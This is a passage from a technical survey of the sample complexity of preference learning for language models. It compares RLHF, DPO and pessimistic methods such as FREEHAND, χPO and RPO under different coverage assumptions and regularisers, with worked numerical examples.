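All-policy coverage enters the bounds through Λ_R and Λ_P, each of which is roughly one over the square root of the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance of feature differences in the data. One badly covered direction makes the bound large, even if no good policy depends on it. Nika and colleagues state that regularised RLHF and DPO do not overcome poor coverage, unlike the pessimistic methods of Zhu and colleagues and of Zhan and colleagues.

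DPO's statistical term shrinks as 1/n and RLHF's as 1/√n, but both methods have a rate of 1/√n once β is chosen to balance DPO's statistical term against its loss from regularisation. Suppose both dimensions are 1,000, there are 100,000 comparisons and both Λ are 1. The statistical term is then 0.1 for RLHF and 0.01/β for DPO. At β = 1 the DPO term is 0.01, but if the best response has reference probability 1%, the loss from regularisation, by this bound, can be as large as 4.6, which is more than the whole reward range. Lowering β reduces that loss but raises the statistical term. Nika and colleagues find that the best β is of order √(d_P/n), here 0.1, which makes the DPO term 0.1 as well. The remaining difference is between d_R and d_P, except that RLHF can also let β approach zero, since its statistical term does not contain β.

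The policy dimension will often be larger than the reward dimension. The logarithm of the KL-optimal policy is log π_ref plus r/β, up to normalisation, so the policy features must be able to express both the reference policy and the reward. If a simple rule explains people's preferences but writing good responses takes a complex policy, RLHF has the easier estimation problem. Nika and colleagues also conclude that RLHF is better when n is smaller than d, which they regard as the usual case for language models. This is weak support for RLHF, because in that case the RLHF bound exceeds 1, the largest possible regret.

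DPO does better in one case, when no linear reward matches the true one exactly. If the best linear reward is off by as much as ε_app on some response, the RLHF bound gains a term 2ε_app that more data can't remove. The DPO bound gains the smaller of that term and one proportional to β, and the β term vanishes as n grows and β falls.

### Coverage through shared features

Density ratios can overstate the difficulty when the rewards of different responses are related. Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, replace them with a condition on prediction errors. Let Δ(x,a) be the difference between a candidate's log-probability and that of the optimal policy π*, after subtracting from each its average under the sampling policy μ. In DPO, β·Δ is the error in the centred implicit reward. Generalised coverage requires a constant C such that, for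 every candidate,

E_{a∼π*}[Δ(x,a)²] ≤ C·E_{a∼μ}[Δ(x,a)²],

averaged over prompts. A candidate that is nearly right on the data must also be nearly right on the responses of π*. If π*/μ never exceeds C, the inequality holds automatically, but it can also hold when π*/μ is infinite.

For example, in a case adapted from Song and colleagues, the data contain only y₁ and y₂, in equal shares, and the reward is linear in two features with weights (0, 2).

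| Response | Features | Reward | Share of the data | Error in estimated reward, relative to y₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | (1, 0) | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| y₂ | (½, ½) | 1 | 1/2 | e |
| y₃ | (0, 1) | 2 | 0 | 2e |

The features of y₃ are twice those of y₂ minus those of y₁. Its lead over y₁ must therefore be twice the lead of y₂, and comparisons between y₁ and y₂ determine both. After centring, the errors are −e/2, e/2 and 3e/2. The mean squared error is e²/4 on the data and 9e²/4 for a policy that always gives y₃, so C = 9 for that policy while its density ratio is infinite. For the KL-optimal policy with a uniform reference policy and β = 1, C is about 6.3. (Song and colleagues print weights of (10, 1), which would make y₁ the best response; their conclusion needs the weights the other way round.)

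In this example, DPO should make both sampled responses less likely, because y₃ is better than either. Song and colleagues use the example to explain why DPO often lowers the probability of preferred and rejected responses together. They also simulated the effect with 100 responses described by 16 features. Training used 10,000 comparisons among 50 of the responses, which did not include the best one. Both DPO and a method with a separate reward model raised the probability of the best response and lowered that of the preferred ones. In a second simulation, 500 responses had unrelated rewards and the data covered half of them. DPO raised the average probability of the uncovered half, with no information about whether those responses were good.

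Learning from comparisons places a stricter requirement on features than learning from numerical rewards. Suppose the features of y₁, y₂ and y₃ are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), so that the reward of y₃ is the sum of the other two. Numerical rewards for y₁ and y₂ would determine the reward of y₃, as in the three-action problem of Zhao and colleagues, but comparisons between y₁ and y₂ would not. Adding 1 to both reward weights raises the rewards of y₁ and y₂ by 1 and the reward of y₃ by 2, without affecting comparisons between y₁ and y₂. A never-sampled response is covered only if its features are a combination of sampled ones with coefficients that add up to 1, as 2 and −1 do in the table.

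Comparisons give no information about features that the compared actions share. Agarwal and colleagues' inequality accounts for this by centring. Zhu and colleagues account for it by building Σ from feature differences and subtracting a reference vector v from the features of the policy they evaluate. In their example, two actions have features (1, 1) and (1, 0), so they share the first feature. Without v, the coverage coefficient can be arbitrarily large, but with v = (1, 0) it is at most 1. They suggest setting v to the most common feature vector in the data.

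### What generalised coverage still assumes

The condition must hold for every candidate policy, although it resembles single-policy coverage because only π* appears on the left of the inequality. A more flexible class makes the condition harder to meet. Suppose one candidate matches π* except that it changes the log-probability of one rare response a relative to all the others. For this candidate, the ratio of the two mean squared errors is about π*(a|x)/μ(a|x), the density ratio again. Linear features keep C small because they do not allow the reward of one response to change alone. Zhu and colleagues hold the features fixed, but note that InstructGPT, an early language model trained with RLHF, continued to train them. A large network trained in full may have enough freedom to change the rewards of some responses almost independently, and the theorems do not quantify that freedom.

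Agarwal and colleagues make three further assumptions about the class. One is realisability, which means that a single candidate minimises the expected loss for every prompt and every pair of responses, including pairs that never occur in the data. They also prove a version for approximate realisability. Another assumption is that the loss curves upwards around that optimum for every candidate. IPO's squared loss curves at a fixed rate, but DPO's logistic loss flattens as the allowed log-ratios grow, which weakens the bound.

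The remaining assumption is that |log π(a|x)| stays below a fixed limit for every candidate policy, prompt and response. No candidate can therefore give a response a probability arbitrarily close to zero, and the limit must be at least the logarithm of the number of possible responses. For 100-token responses and a vocabulary of 50,000, this is about 1,080. Shared features can remove an infinite density ratio from the bound, but the guarantee would still be vacuous for a DPO loss whose curvature shrinks exponentially with log-ratios of this size.

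## The position that covering one good policy is enough

A greedy learner needs good coverage of two policies because it treats every estimated reward as correct, including the reward of the policy it chooses. A pessimistic learner scores each policy by the lowest value consistent with the comparisons, and returns the policy with the highest score. A badly covered policy has a wide range of possible values, so its score is low. The number of comparisons needed then depends on how well the data cover one good comparison policy, regardless of how well they cover the other policies the learner could have chosen.

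### Why the second coefficient disappears

Suppose a learner keeps a set of reward functions that all fit the comparisons reasonably well, and the true reward is one of them. The learner again measures each policy against a fixed baseline μ. Let L(π) be the smallest lead of π over the baseline that any reward function in the set gives, and let π̂ be the policy with the largest L. If err(π) is the most by which a reward function in the set can underrate the lead of π, then

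J(π̂) − J(μ) ≥ L(π̂) ≥ L(π) ≥ J(π) − J(μ) − err(π).

The first inequality holds because the true reward is in the set, so the learned policy π̂ can't be worse than its lowest score. The second holds because π̂ has the largest L. Together they give J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ err(π), which contains no term for the coverage of π̂.

In the earlier example where more data failed to help, the best response, y₁, was compared only once with y₃, whose reward is 1 lower. If y₃ won, the greedy policy always chose it. Now suppose the learner keeps every reward function whose log-likelihood is within 3 of the maximum, and uses y₁ as the baseline. If the reward bounds allow it, y₃ could still be 2.9 worse than y₁ after one win, because a response that much worse wins 5% of comparisons. The lowest score of y₃ is therefore −2.9, while that of y₁ is zero, so the learner chooses y₁. For its lowest score to rise above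 zero, y₃ would have to win five comparisons in a row, which happens about once in 700 attempts.

When y₃ is really the best response, a pessimistic learner stays with y₁ and loses the difference in reward. Single-policy guarantees permit this, since they ensure only that the learner does about as well as the policies that the data cover.

### Confidence sets and FREEHAND

For linear rewards, the set of plausible reward functions has a simple shape. Zhu and colleagues keep all weight vectors θ for which (θ̂ − θ)ᵀΣ(θ̂ − θ) is at most some γ², where θ̂ is the maximum-likelihood estimate and Σ is the covariance matrix of feature differences. This set is an ellipsoid, so the lowest score has a formula:

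L(π) = θ̂ᵀu − γ·√(uᵀΣ⁻¹u),

where u is the average feature vector of π minus the reference vector v. The penalty is large when u points in a direction in which the compared responses seldom differed. Regret against any comparison policy is at most twice that policy's own penalty.

Zhan and colleagues extend the idea to general reward classes with an algorithm called FREEHAND. It first fits a reward model by maximum likelihood, then keeps every candidate whose log-likelihood is within ζ of the maximum. The slack ζ is a constant times log(N/δ), where N is the bracketing number that measures the size of the class. Finally, FREEHAND returns the policy with the best worst-case lead over a baseline distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, its regret against a target policy π is at most of order

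C_r·κ·√(log(N/δ)/n).

The coefficient C_r is based on prediction error from the change of distribution, and the factor κ comes from inverting the preference curve. C_r is zero when the target is the baseline. So if the baseline is the policy that generated one response of each pair, FREEHAND does at least as well as that policy whenever the guarantee holds.

No method can make regret depend much less on coverage. Zhan and colleagues prove that if the data cover the optimal policy with a worst-case ratio of at most C, then for large n every algorithm has regret of at least order √((C − 1)/n) on some problem. A pessimistic method doesn't need data that cover the other policies, but its worst-case regret still depends on how well the data cover the target policy.

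The obstacle is computational, because for each policy under consideration FREEHAND has to find the least favourable reward function that fits the data. The ellipsoid formula gives this function for a linear class, but there is no similar formula for neural networks, and Zhan and colleagues call the step hard in general. They suggest moving the likelihood constraint into the objective with a Lagrange multiplier, but don't give a sample complexity for that version.

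### A penalty that grows as fast as the error

Huang and colleagues replace the set of reward functions with a penalty that depends only on the policy. The average reward error under a policy π is at most √(C^π)·s, where s is the root mean square error on the data. Suppose a learner has an estimated reward r̂ and maximises E_π[r̂] − β·C^π. Compared with any other policy π, its regret is then

J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ √(C^π)·s + β·C^π + [√(C^π̂)·s − β·C^π̂].

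The bracket contains everything that depends on the coverage of the learned policy. Write x for √(C^π̂). The bracket becomes xs − βx², which is never larger than s²/(4β), however large x is. So

J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ √(C^π)·s + β·C^π + s²/(4β).

Huang and colleagues call the second term bias and the third overoptimisation. The bias comes from penalising the comparison policy and grows with β. The overoptimisation term bounds how much the learner can lose by moving to responses whose rewards it overestimates, and shrinks as β grows. Setting β to s/(2√(C^π)) makes these two terms equal, and the whole bound is then 2√(C^π)·s.

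This penalty amounts to regularisation with the χ² divergence,

χ²(π‖π_ref) = ½·E_{π_ref}[(π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x) − 1)²],

because C^π = 1 + 2χ²(π‖π_ref). The KL divergence grows too slowly to play the same part. For a policy that always gives a response with reference probability one in a million, the reward error can be as large as 1,000s, but the KL divergence is only 13.8. To cancel the error, β would have to be at least 72 times s, and for rarer responses it would have to be larger still. The KL penalty does hold the policy back, but its size does not track how unreliable the estimated reward has become.

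### From the penalty to χPO

A developer could train a reward model and then optimise a policy against it with the χ² penalty. Huang and colleagues' main algorithm, χ²-preference optimisation (χPO), avoids the separate reward model the same way DPO does.

DPO relies on the fact that the reward can be recovered from the optimal policy. A similar formula holds for other penalties of the form β·Σ_a π_ref(a|x)·f(π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)), provided the optimal policy gives every response a positive probability:

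r(x,a) = β·f′(π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)) + a constant for the prompt.

For the KL divergence, f(z) = z·log z, and f′(z) is log z plus a constant, which leads to DPO. For the χ² divergence, f(z) = ½(z − 1)², and f′(z) = z − 1.

Used alone, the χ² penalty breaks the condition that probabilities be positive. For example, if two responses each have reference probability ½, their rewards are 1 and 0, and β = 0.1, the χ²-optimal policy always gives the better response. The ratios of its probabilities to the reference probabilities are 2 and 0. The reward gap recovered from these ratios is 0.1 × (2 − 0) = 0.2, although the true gap is 1. The worse response already has probability zero, so a larger reward gap could not change the policy.

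χPO therefore adds the KL divergence to the χ² divergence. The derivative of the combined penalty is

φ(z) = z + log z.

Since log z tends to −∞ as z approaches zero, every finite reward now corresponds to a positive probability. In the example with two responses, the worse one keeps a probability of about 0.03%, and the formula returns the correct gap. Huang and colleagues prove that z + γ·log z gives the same guarantee for any γ greater than 0 and at most 1. The KL term keeps the formula valid, and the χ² term supplies the pessimism.

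The χPO loss is the DPO loss with φ in place of the logarithm:

L(π) = −Σ log σ(clip[β·φ(π(a⁺|x)/π_ref(a⁺|x)) − β·φ(π(a⁻|x)/π_ref(a⁻|x))]),

where clip limits the difference to between −2R_max and 2R_max. For responses that become rarer than under π_ref, φ behaves much like the logarithm. For those that become much more common, the linear term dominates. In DPO, making a response 1,000 times as likely corresponds to an implicit reward of 6.9β relative to a response whose probability is unchanged. In χPO it corresponds to about 1,006β, so a given estimated reward raises the probability far less.

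This removes the exponential in R_max/β from the optimal policy's probability ratios. Both policies' probabilities add up to 1, so some response must have a ratio of at most 1, where φ is at most φ(1) = 1. No other response has a reward more than R_max higher, so any ratio z satisfies z + log z ≤ 1 + R_max/β, and hence z ≤ 1 + R_max/β. At R_max = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is 11, compared with about 22,000 under the KL penalty.

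The regret bound above assumed that the learner maximises its penalised estimated reward, but χPO only fits labels. Huang and colleagues close this gap with a lemma. If a policy π̄ gives every response a positive probability, and its implicit reward is defined as r̄ = β·φ(π̄/π_ref), then π̄ maximises the expected value of r̄ minus the combined penalty. The derivative of this objective with respect to the probability of one response is r̄ − β·φ(π/π_ref), which is zero for every response at π = π̄. Since the objective is concave, π̄ is a maximum over all policies. Any policy χPO returns therefore maximises its own penalised implicit reward.

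DPO's learned policy also maximises its own implicit reward minus a penalty, in this case the KL divergence. But the KL penalty is too small to cancel the error in the bracket, so the bound still depends on the coverage of the learned policy.

### The guarantee and the choice of β

The theorem requires the candidate class Π to contain the policy that is optimal under the combined penalty. It also requires the implicit rewards of any two responses to differ by at most V_max, which Huang and colleagues suggest enforcing by clipping. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of χPO against every policy π* is then at most of order

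V_max·exp(2R_max)·√(C^π*·log(|Π|/δ)/n) + β·C^π* + V_max²·exp(4R_max)·log(|Π|/δ)/(βn).

These are the three terms of the earlier bound, with s replaced by its statistical limit. If β suits the chosen π*, the regret is of order

V_max·exp(2R_max)·√(C^π*·log(|Π|/δ)/n).

Regret of at most ε therefore needs n of order V_max²·exp(4R_max)·C^π*·log(|Π|/δ)/ε². With R_max = 1, V_max = 2, C^π* = 2, a million candidate policies, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, this is about 730,000 comparisons, times an unspecified constant. The coverage coefficient contributes only a factor of 2, while 1/ε² contributes 100 and the exponential about 55. The exponential comes from the logistic curve, and pessimism does not remove it.

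The best β depends on C^π*, which the developer doesn't know. If β is set to s, up to a constant, the bound grows with C^π* instead of its square root, and the number of comparisons needed grows with (C^π*)² instead of C^π*. For a policy with C^π* = 100, not knowing the right β can therefore require a hundred times as many comparisons. Huang and colleagues show that when the candidates come from a class of bounded reward functions, a single value of β achieves the better rate against all comparison policies at once. But that value depends on the true expected reward of each policy, and they say it is unclear how to select it from data. FREEHAND avoids this problem because its slack ζ depends only on δ and the size of the reward class. Its coefficient C_r can also be much smaller than a density ratio when rewards share features. Huang and colleagues say this advantage seems out of reach for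 their techniques.

The pessimistic analysis requires about 1/ε² comparisons, fewer than an all-policy argument would, even though the data cover every candidate policy. The coverage coefficient for the whole class is about 1 + V_max/β, because the bound on implicit rewards limits each candidate's probability ratio to that value. An all-policy argument would then give regret of order √(V_max/β)·s + β·C^π*. For a fixed comparison policy, the best β is of order s^(2/3), which makes the regret of order n^(−1/3) and requires about 1/ε³ comparisons. The cancellation in the bracket therefore improves the result. Huang and colleagues also describe the all-policy route as possible but loose.

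χ²-RLHF is the version with a separate reward model. Its bound has R_max in place of V_max, because clipping a reward model's output is easier than restricting all pairs of response probabilities. This version needs a modified penalty, the average of π/(π_ref + ηπ) under π, which never exceeds 1/η. Without the modification, a few prompts with very large density ratios could distort a penalty estimated from a finite sample of prompts, and the guarantee would again depend on the largest ratio in the policy class. The bound also gains a term of order R_max·√(log(|Π|/δ)/m), where m is the number of unlabelled prompts, which are much cheaper to collect than human preferences.

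### Four responses and a wrong reward estimate

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference between DPO and χPO with one prompt and four responses. Two responses, a₁ and a₂, are so rare that a dataset of n comparisons often contains neither. The reward class contains two functions, which give a₀ and a₃ the same rewards but differ on which rare response is good. The table shows the case where n = 100, β = 0.1, a₁ is truly good and a₂ bad, and the learner has chosen the wrong reward function.

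| Response | π_ref | True reward | Estimated reward | DPO policy | χPO policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₀ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.93 |
| a₁ | 0.005 | 1 | 0 | 0.00003 | 0.0004 |
| a₂ | 0.005 | 0 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| a₃ | 0.49 | 0 | 0 | 0.003 | 0.04 |

The probability that none of the 200 sampled responses is a₁ or a₂ is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. Both reward functions then fit the labels equally well, and a tie-break may select the wrong one. No method could reliably find a₁ from such data, since the policy that always gives a₁ has C^π = 200. A learner might still match the policy that always gives a₀, which has C^π = 2 and an expected reward of 0.5.

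DPO multiplies the reference probability of a₂ by 119, so it gives that bad response 60% of the time and has a regret of about 0.30 against a₀. With the same wrong estimate, χPO multiplies the probability by only 5.7, so it gives a₂ about 3% of the time and has a regret of about 0.03.

The comparison depends on β.

| β | Bad response under DPO | Regret of DPO | Bad response under χPO | Regret of χPO |
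|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.995 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.19 |

At the two larger values of β, χPO does slightly worse than DPO because its stronger penalty keeps it closer to the reference policy, so it gives a₃ too often. But χPO tolerates a small β better. With the best β for each method, regret is about 0.08 for DPO and 0.02 for χPO.

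With a single prompt, a careful choice of β largely fixes DPO. At β = 1/log n, its regret is about 1/√n, or 0.01 for n = 10,000, which is the rate the theorem guarantees for χPO. To show that no choice of β works in every case, Huang and colleagues add a second prompt, on which a₀ has a small reward of log 2/(2·log n) and the other responses have zero reward. If β is at most 1/(2·log n), DPO gives the bad response too often on the first prompt. If β is larger, DPO stays so close to the reference policy that it gives a₀ at most two thirds of the time on the second. With both prompts, DPO's regret is therefore at least log 2/(16·log n) for every β.

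That bound falls extremely slowly. With 100 million comparisons, DPO with the best β still has a regret of about 0.004, while χPO with β = 1/√n has a regret of about 0.000006. Lowering the bound for DPO to 0.001 takes more than 10¹⁸ comparisons. The reward on the second prompt changes with n, so the bound describes the worst problem at each dataset size, not the learning curve on any one problem.

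### Whether a supervised loss gives the same protection

A simpler proposal keeps the DPO loss and adds a supervised loss that raises the probability of responses from a trusted source. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, call this method regularised preference optimisation (RPO) and derive it from a form of pessimism. They illustrate it with a dataset of one comparison, in which a beats b and a third response c never appears. The DPO loss is smallest when b has probability zero, however the remaining probability is divided between a and c. Adding −log π(a) moves all the probability to a.

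The general argument starts from an objective close to the Lagrangian version of FREEHAND:

max_π min_r { η·(E_π[r] − E_{π_base}[r] − β·KL(π‖π_ref)) + ℓ(r) },

where ℓ(r) is the average negative log-likelihood of the labels, π_base is a baseline policy and η sets the degree of pessimism. For each policy, the inner minimum picks a reward function that makes the policy look bad without fitting the labels too badly. Liu and colleagues prove a single-policy guarantee for this max-min problem with any realisable class of bounded rewards of finite complexity. Leaving out the complexity of the class, the regret is of order

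(exp(2R_max)·(C_r² + 1) + KL(π‖π_ref))/√n.

The coefficient C_r is the same as in FREEHAND, but here it is squared. Because C_r² can be as large as the density ratio, the dependence on coverage resembles that of χPO with an untuned β.

To make this trainable, Liu and colleagues swap the order of the maximum and the minimum. For a fixed reward function, the best policy π_r has the closed form from KL-regularised RLHF, and its value is β·log Z. Subtracting the baseline's reward from this value leaves −β·log(π_r/π_ref), averaged over responses from π_base. The objective becomes the DPO loss plus ηβ times the supervised loss E_{π_base}[−log π]. In their experiments, π_base is the distribution of preferred responses in the dataset.

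Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, derive nearly the same loss in a different way. They penalise a reward estimate by the value its best policy would achieve under that estimate. Among reward functions that fit the labels similarly well, the method therefore favours one whose best policy has a lower estimated value. Reversing the sign of the penalty gives an optimistic method for collecting new comparisons online. They prove their guarantees for linear rewards.

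The dispute is over the exchange of maximum and minimum. Liu and colleagues assume that the objective is "convex-like" over the reward class. This holds if the average of any two reward functions in the class is also in the class. Averaging two rewards corresponds to taking the geometric mean of their KL-optimal policies and rescaling it. Linear rewards satisfy this condition, but averaging the outputs of two neural networks generally gives a function that no single network of the same size computes.

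Huang and colleagues use their two-prompt problem to prove that the supervised loss can fail without this condition. On the prompt where the two reward functions disagree, their KL-optimal policies differ only in that the probabilities of a₁ and a₂ are swapped. The reference policy gives a₁ and a₂ equal probability, so the supervised loss under π_ref is the same for both policies. Using the preferred responses in the data as the baseline would not help, because the data contain only a₀ and a₃, on which the policies agree. The learner can therefore still choose the wrong policy, whatever the weight on the supervised loss. In the one-prompt version, its regret remains 0.30 at n = 100 and β = 0.1.

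The original max-min problem doesn't have this difficulty. Its solution protects against both reward functions by giving a₁ and a₂ equal probability, and its regret at the same β is about 0.003. The exchange loses this solution because it requires choosing a single reward function from the class. If the class also contained the average of the two, with a reward of ½ for a₀, a₁ and a₂, any positive weight on the supervised loss would lead to the average being chosen, because it fits the labels equally well and its supervised loss is lower by 0.89. The resulting policy would be the max-min solution.

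The positive and negative theorems are therefore consistent, but they don't settle which describes language models better. The counterexample shows that the convexity condition can't simply be dropped, which undercuts any claim that a supervised loss makes DPO safe for general model classes. But it uses an unlucky tie-break and a class of only two reward functions, with none in between. A large network can represent many intermediate functions, and if it can approximate the averages that matter, the supervised loss may work much as Liu and colleagues intend. In their 2024 experiments, RPO outperformed DPO on two series of Zephyr chat models. This doesn't settle the question, because a supervised loss could help in practice without providing a worst-case guarantee. χPO avoids the question because it builds pessimism into the link function, and its theorem doesn't require convexity.

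## The position that error should be measured against a regularised or target policy

The pessimistic guarantees for plain regret require about 1/ε² comparisons, which gives an error of order 1/√n. Two lines of work require only about 1/ε, which gives an error of order 1/n, because they measure error differently. Zhao and colleagues bound regularised regret, and *Beyond RLHF* bounds the KL divergence from an ideal language model.

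### Why regularised regret is quadratic in the reward error

For a single prompt, let

F(r) = β log Σ_a π_ref(a)·exp(r(a)/β)

be the highest value of the regularised objective when the reward is r. The derivative of F with respect to r(a) is the probability that the KL-optimal policy gives to a. A learner with estimate r̂ returns the policy π̂ that is optimal for r̂, so its regularised regret is

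F(r) − F(r̂) − E_π̂[r − r̂].

The regret is the gap at r between F and its tangent at r̂. The first-order terms cancel, and by Taylor's theorem the regret is exactly Var(r̂ − r)/(2β). The variance is over responses from a policy π_mid, which is KL-optimal for some reward between r and r̂. In the three-response example with β = 1, overrating the uncommon response by 0.2 gives a regret of 0.0035, and overrating it by 0.1 gives 0.0008.

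Zhao and colleagues use a slightly looser form, η·E[(r̂ − r)²] under π_mid, where η = 1/β is the inverse temperature. The squared reward error on the data shrinks like 1/n, so the regret can too. Because of the factor η, the bound becomes looser as the penalty becomes weaker.

### Why underrating is cheaper than overrating

The policy π_mid depends on the estimate, so applying this bound directly requires data that cover every policy the learner might return. Heyang Zhao, Chenlu Ye and colleagues had obtained the 1/ε rate in 2024 under that condition. Zhao and colleagues replace the condition with single-policy coverage by making the estimate pessimistic for every response.

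Suppose r̂ is at most r everywhere. Moving from r towards r̂ then takes probability away from the responses that r̂ underrates most, which have the largest squared errors. The average squared error is therefore largest at the start of the path, under π_β, so the regret is at most η·E[(r̂ − r)²] under π_β. An overrated response has the opposite effect because it gains probability along the path.

Overrating a rare response can cause much more regret than underrating it by the same amount. Suppose all responses to a prompt have the same reward, one of them has reference probability 1%, and β = 0.1. If the estimate overrates that response by 1, the learned policy produces it 99.5% of the time and has a regularised regret of 0.46. Underrating it by 1 leads to a regret of 0.001.

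The algorithm fits rewards to numerical feedback by least squares, then subtracts a penalty proportional to D(x,a) from each estimate. D(x,a)² is the largest ratio, over pairs of candidate reward functions, of their squared difference at (x,a) to their mean squared difference on the data. The algorithm outputs the KL-optimal policy for the reduced rewards. Unlike FREEHAND, it does not search for the least favourable reward function for each policy, but it does need D. There is a formula for D when rewards are linear, and Zhao and colleagues point to heuristic approximations for neural networks.

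For small ε, the number of samples that suffices is of order

η·D²_π·log N/ε,

where D²_π is the average of D(x,a)² over responses from π_β, and N is the number of candidate rewards at a suitable precision. The guarantee is for π_β only, whereas the χPO guarantee holds against any comparison policy.

### A lower bound, and where the fast rate stops

Zhao and colleagues also prove that coverage must multiply the sample complexity. Their construction has S prompts with two responses each. The rare response has reference probability 1/C, and its reward exceeds the other's by β·log(C − 1) plus or minus a small amount δ. Without δ, the optimal policy would choose each response with probability 1/2. The learner has to determine whether δ is added or subtracted for each prompt.

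The rare response to a given prompt appears about n/(SC) times, so the learner cannot reliably find the sign when δ is about √(SC/n). The cost of getting it wrong depends on δ relative to β:

- When δ is below about 2β, the optimal policies for the two signs are fairly close, and a mistake costs order ηδ².
- When δ is larger, the two optimal policies favour opposite responses, and a mistake costs order δ.

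Substituting for δ shows that every algorithm needs at least order

C·log N·min{η/ε, 1/ε²}

samples on some problem of this kind, since log N is proportional to S. The construction works for C between 2 and exp(η/4).

The smaller term in the minimum changes when ε equals β. At β = 0.1, an error of 0.01 requires a factor of 1,000 instead of 10,000, but an error of 0.1 requires 100 either way. The fast rate therefore helps only when the developer wants an error below β. As β falls, the fast rate applies to a smaller range of errors, and C can grow exponentially.

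The upper and lower bounds do not quite match. For linear rewards with d features, D²_π equals d even when the policy is π_ref itself, whose density ratio is 1. Since log N is also of order d, the upper bound can contain d² where the lower bound contains d. Zhao and colleagues do not close this gap.

### Other penalties and the price of coverage

With a suitable penalty, the bound on the number of samples does not depend on coverage. An f-divergence penalty averages f(π/π_ref) over responses from π_ref. Zhao and colleagues prove that if f is strongly convex, meaning its second derivative is at least some α > 0, then order η·log N/(αε) samples are enough, without pessimism. They also prove a matching lower bound. The χ² divergence satisfies the condition with α = 1, but the KL divergence does not, because the second derivative of z·log z is 1/z, which approaches zero as the ratio z grows.

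The reason is that probabilities respond to rewards at different rates under the two penalties. Under the KL penalty, a small increase in a response's estimated reward raises its probability in proportion to its current probability, which may already be far above π_ref. Under the χ² penalty, the increase is at most η·π_ref(a) times the change in reward. The regret is therefore at most η times the mean squared reward error under π_ref, E[(r̂ − r)²], which the data directly limit. In the example, overrating the 1% response by 1 gives a χ²-regularised regret of 0.05.

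Reversing the arguments of the KL divergence gives KL(π_ref‖π), which penalises a policy for dropping responses that π_ref gives, but hardly at all for concentrating on one that is rare under π_ref. Zhao, Ji and colleagues study this penalty in *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) and obtain a 1/ε rate from numerical rewards with a pessimistic method. Their bound contains both D²_π and the worst-case coefficient of the optimal policy. Under this penalty, the optimal policy is proportional to π_ref(a)/(λ − r(a)), where λ is a constant above the highest reward.

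The table shows what each penalty does when the best response has a probability of one in a million under the reference policy, its reward is 1 higher than every other response's, and β = 0.1.

| Penalty | Probability of the best response under the optimal policy | Samples needed, up to constants |
|---|---|---|
| KL(π‖π_ref) | 2.2% | η·D²_π·log N/ε |
| χ²(π‖π_ref) | 0.0011% | η·log N/ε |
| KL(π_ref‖π) | 90% | η·C·D²_π·log N/ε |

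The χ² penalty needs no coverage because its optimal policy almost never gives the rare response. With KL(π_ref‖π), the optimal policy gives the rare response most of the time, so C is about 900,000 and the fast rate is of little use. We don't yet know whether that much coverage is necessary, because the lower bound for this penalty uses a uniform reference policy. For two actions, the lower bound changes from order η/n to order 1/√n as η grows, as with the usual KL penalty.

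Simulations by Zhao and colleagues in 2025 agree with the theory. They used numerical rewards, 100 actions and 20 features. Sampling policies with different coverage led to consistently different regret under the KL penalty, but to nearly equal regret under the χ² penalty once the sample size was large.

### Comparisons instead of numerical rewards

Zhao and colleagues extend these results to human preferences by replacing least squares with maximum likelihood under the Bradley–Terry model. The estimate is then pessimistic only up to an unknown shift for each prompt, but this shift does not change the KL-optimal policy. They redefine D to allow for the shift and again obtain sample complexities of order 1/ε, with a coverage factor for the KL penalty but not for strongly convex f.

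These theorems assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, so their stated rates treat the exponential factor from the logistic curve as a constant. Numerical rewards with a wider range could be rescaled, along with their noise and β, but with Bradley–Terry labels the rescaling would change the win rates. The fast rate changes the power of ε but does not remove the exponential dependence on the reward range.

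The lower bound for comparisons also slows to a 1/ε² rate as η grows. The printed theorem has C² in the 1/ε² term, but the construction in its proof supports only C, as with numerical rewards. This discrepancy does not affect the fast-rate term, ηC·log N/ε.

### What a fast rate implies for raw reward

Plain regret also includes the loss from regularisation, so against a comparison policy π it is at most

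regularised regret + β·KL(π‖π_ref).

If π always gives a response whose probability under the reference policy is p, the second term is β·log(1/p). Guaranteeing plain regret of at most ε this way requires β of order ε/log(1/p), which makes η/ε of order log(1/p)/ε².

If a response has reference probability one in a million and the allowed plain regret of 0.1 is split equally between the two terms, then β must be at most 0.0036. This makes η at least 276 and the fast-rate factor η/ε at least about 5,500. The slow-rate factor 1/ε² is 400, so the fast-rate bound is worse than the slow one at this value of β.

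The same conversion brings coverage back for the χ² penalty. Let s be the root mean square reward error under π_ref. Plain regret against π is at most

s²/β + β·(C^π − 1)/2,

and the best choice of β makes this s·√(2(C^π − 1)). Since s² is of order log N/n, the number of samples needed is again of order C^π·log N/ε². This has the same dependence on coverage and ε as the χPO guarantee of Huang and colleagues. The χ² penalty removes coverage from the cost of finding its own optimal policy, but that policy may be far from the comparison policy when C^π is large.

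The fast rate helps a developer who wants π_β at a fixed β, perhaps because the reference policy has good qualities that the reward doesn't capture. It changes little for a developer who uses the penalty only to control estimation error and lowers β as data accumulate.

### An ideal language model as the target

Regularised regret measures distance from a target policy, since it equals β·KL(π̂‖π_β). Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward of a response can be replaced by its average log-odds of beating a response from a baseline distribution, so *Preference learning made easy* (2025) writes this target without mentioning a reward. The target can also be chosen on other grounds. *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* separates the choice of target from the method of approximating it, and one of its example targets is the distribution closest to the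 starting model among those that never produce a curse word.

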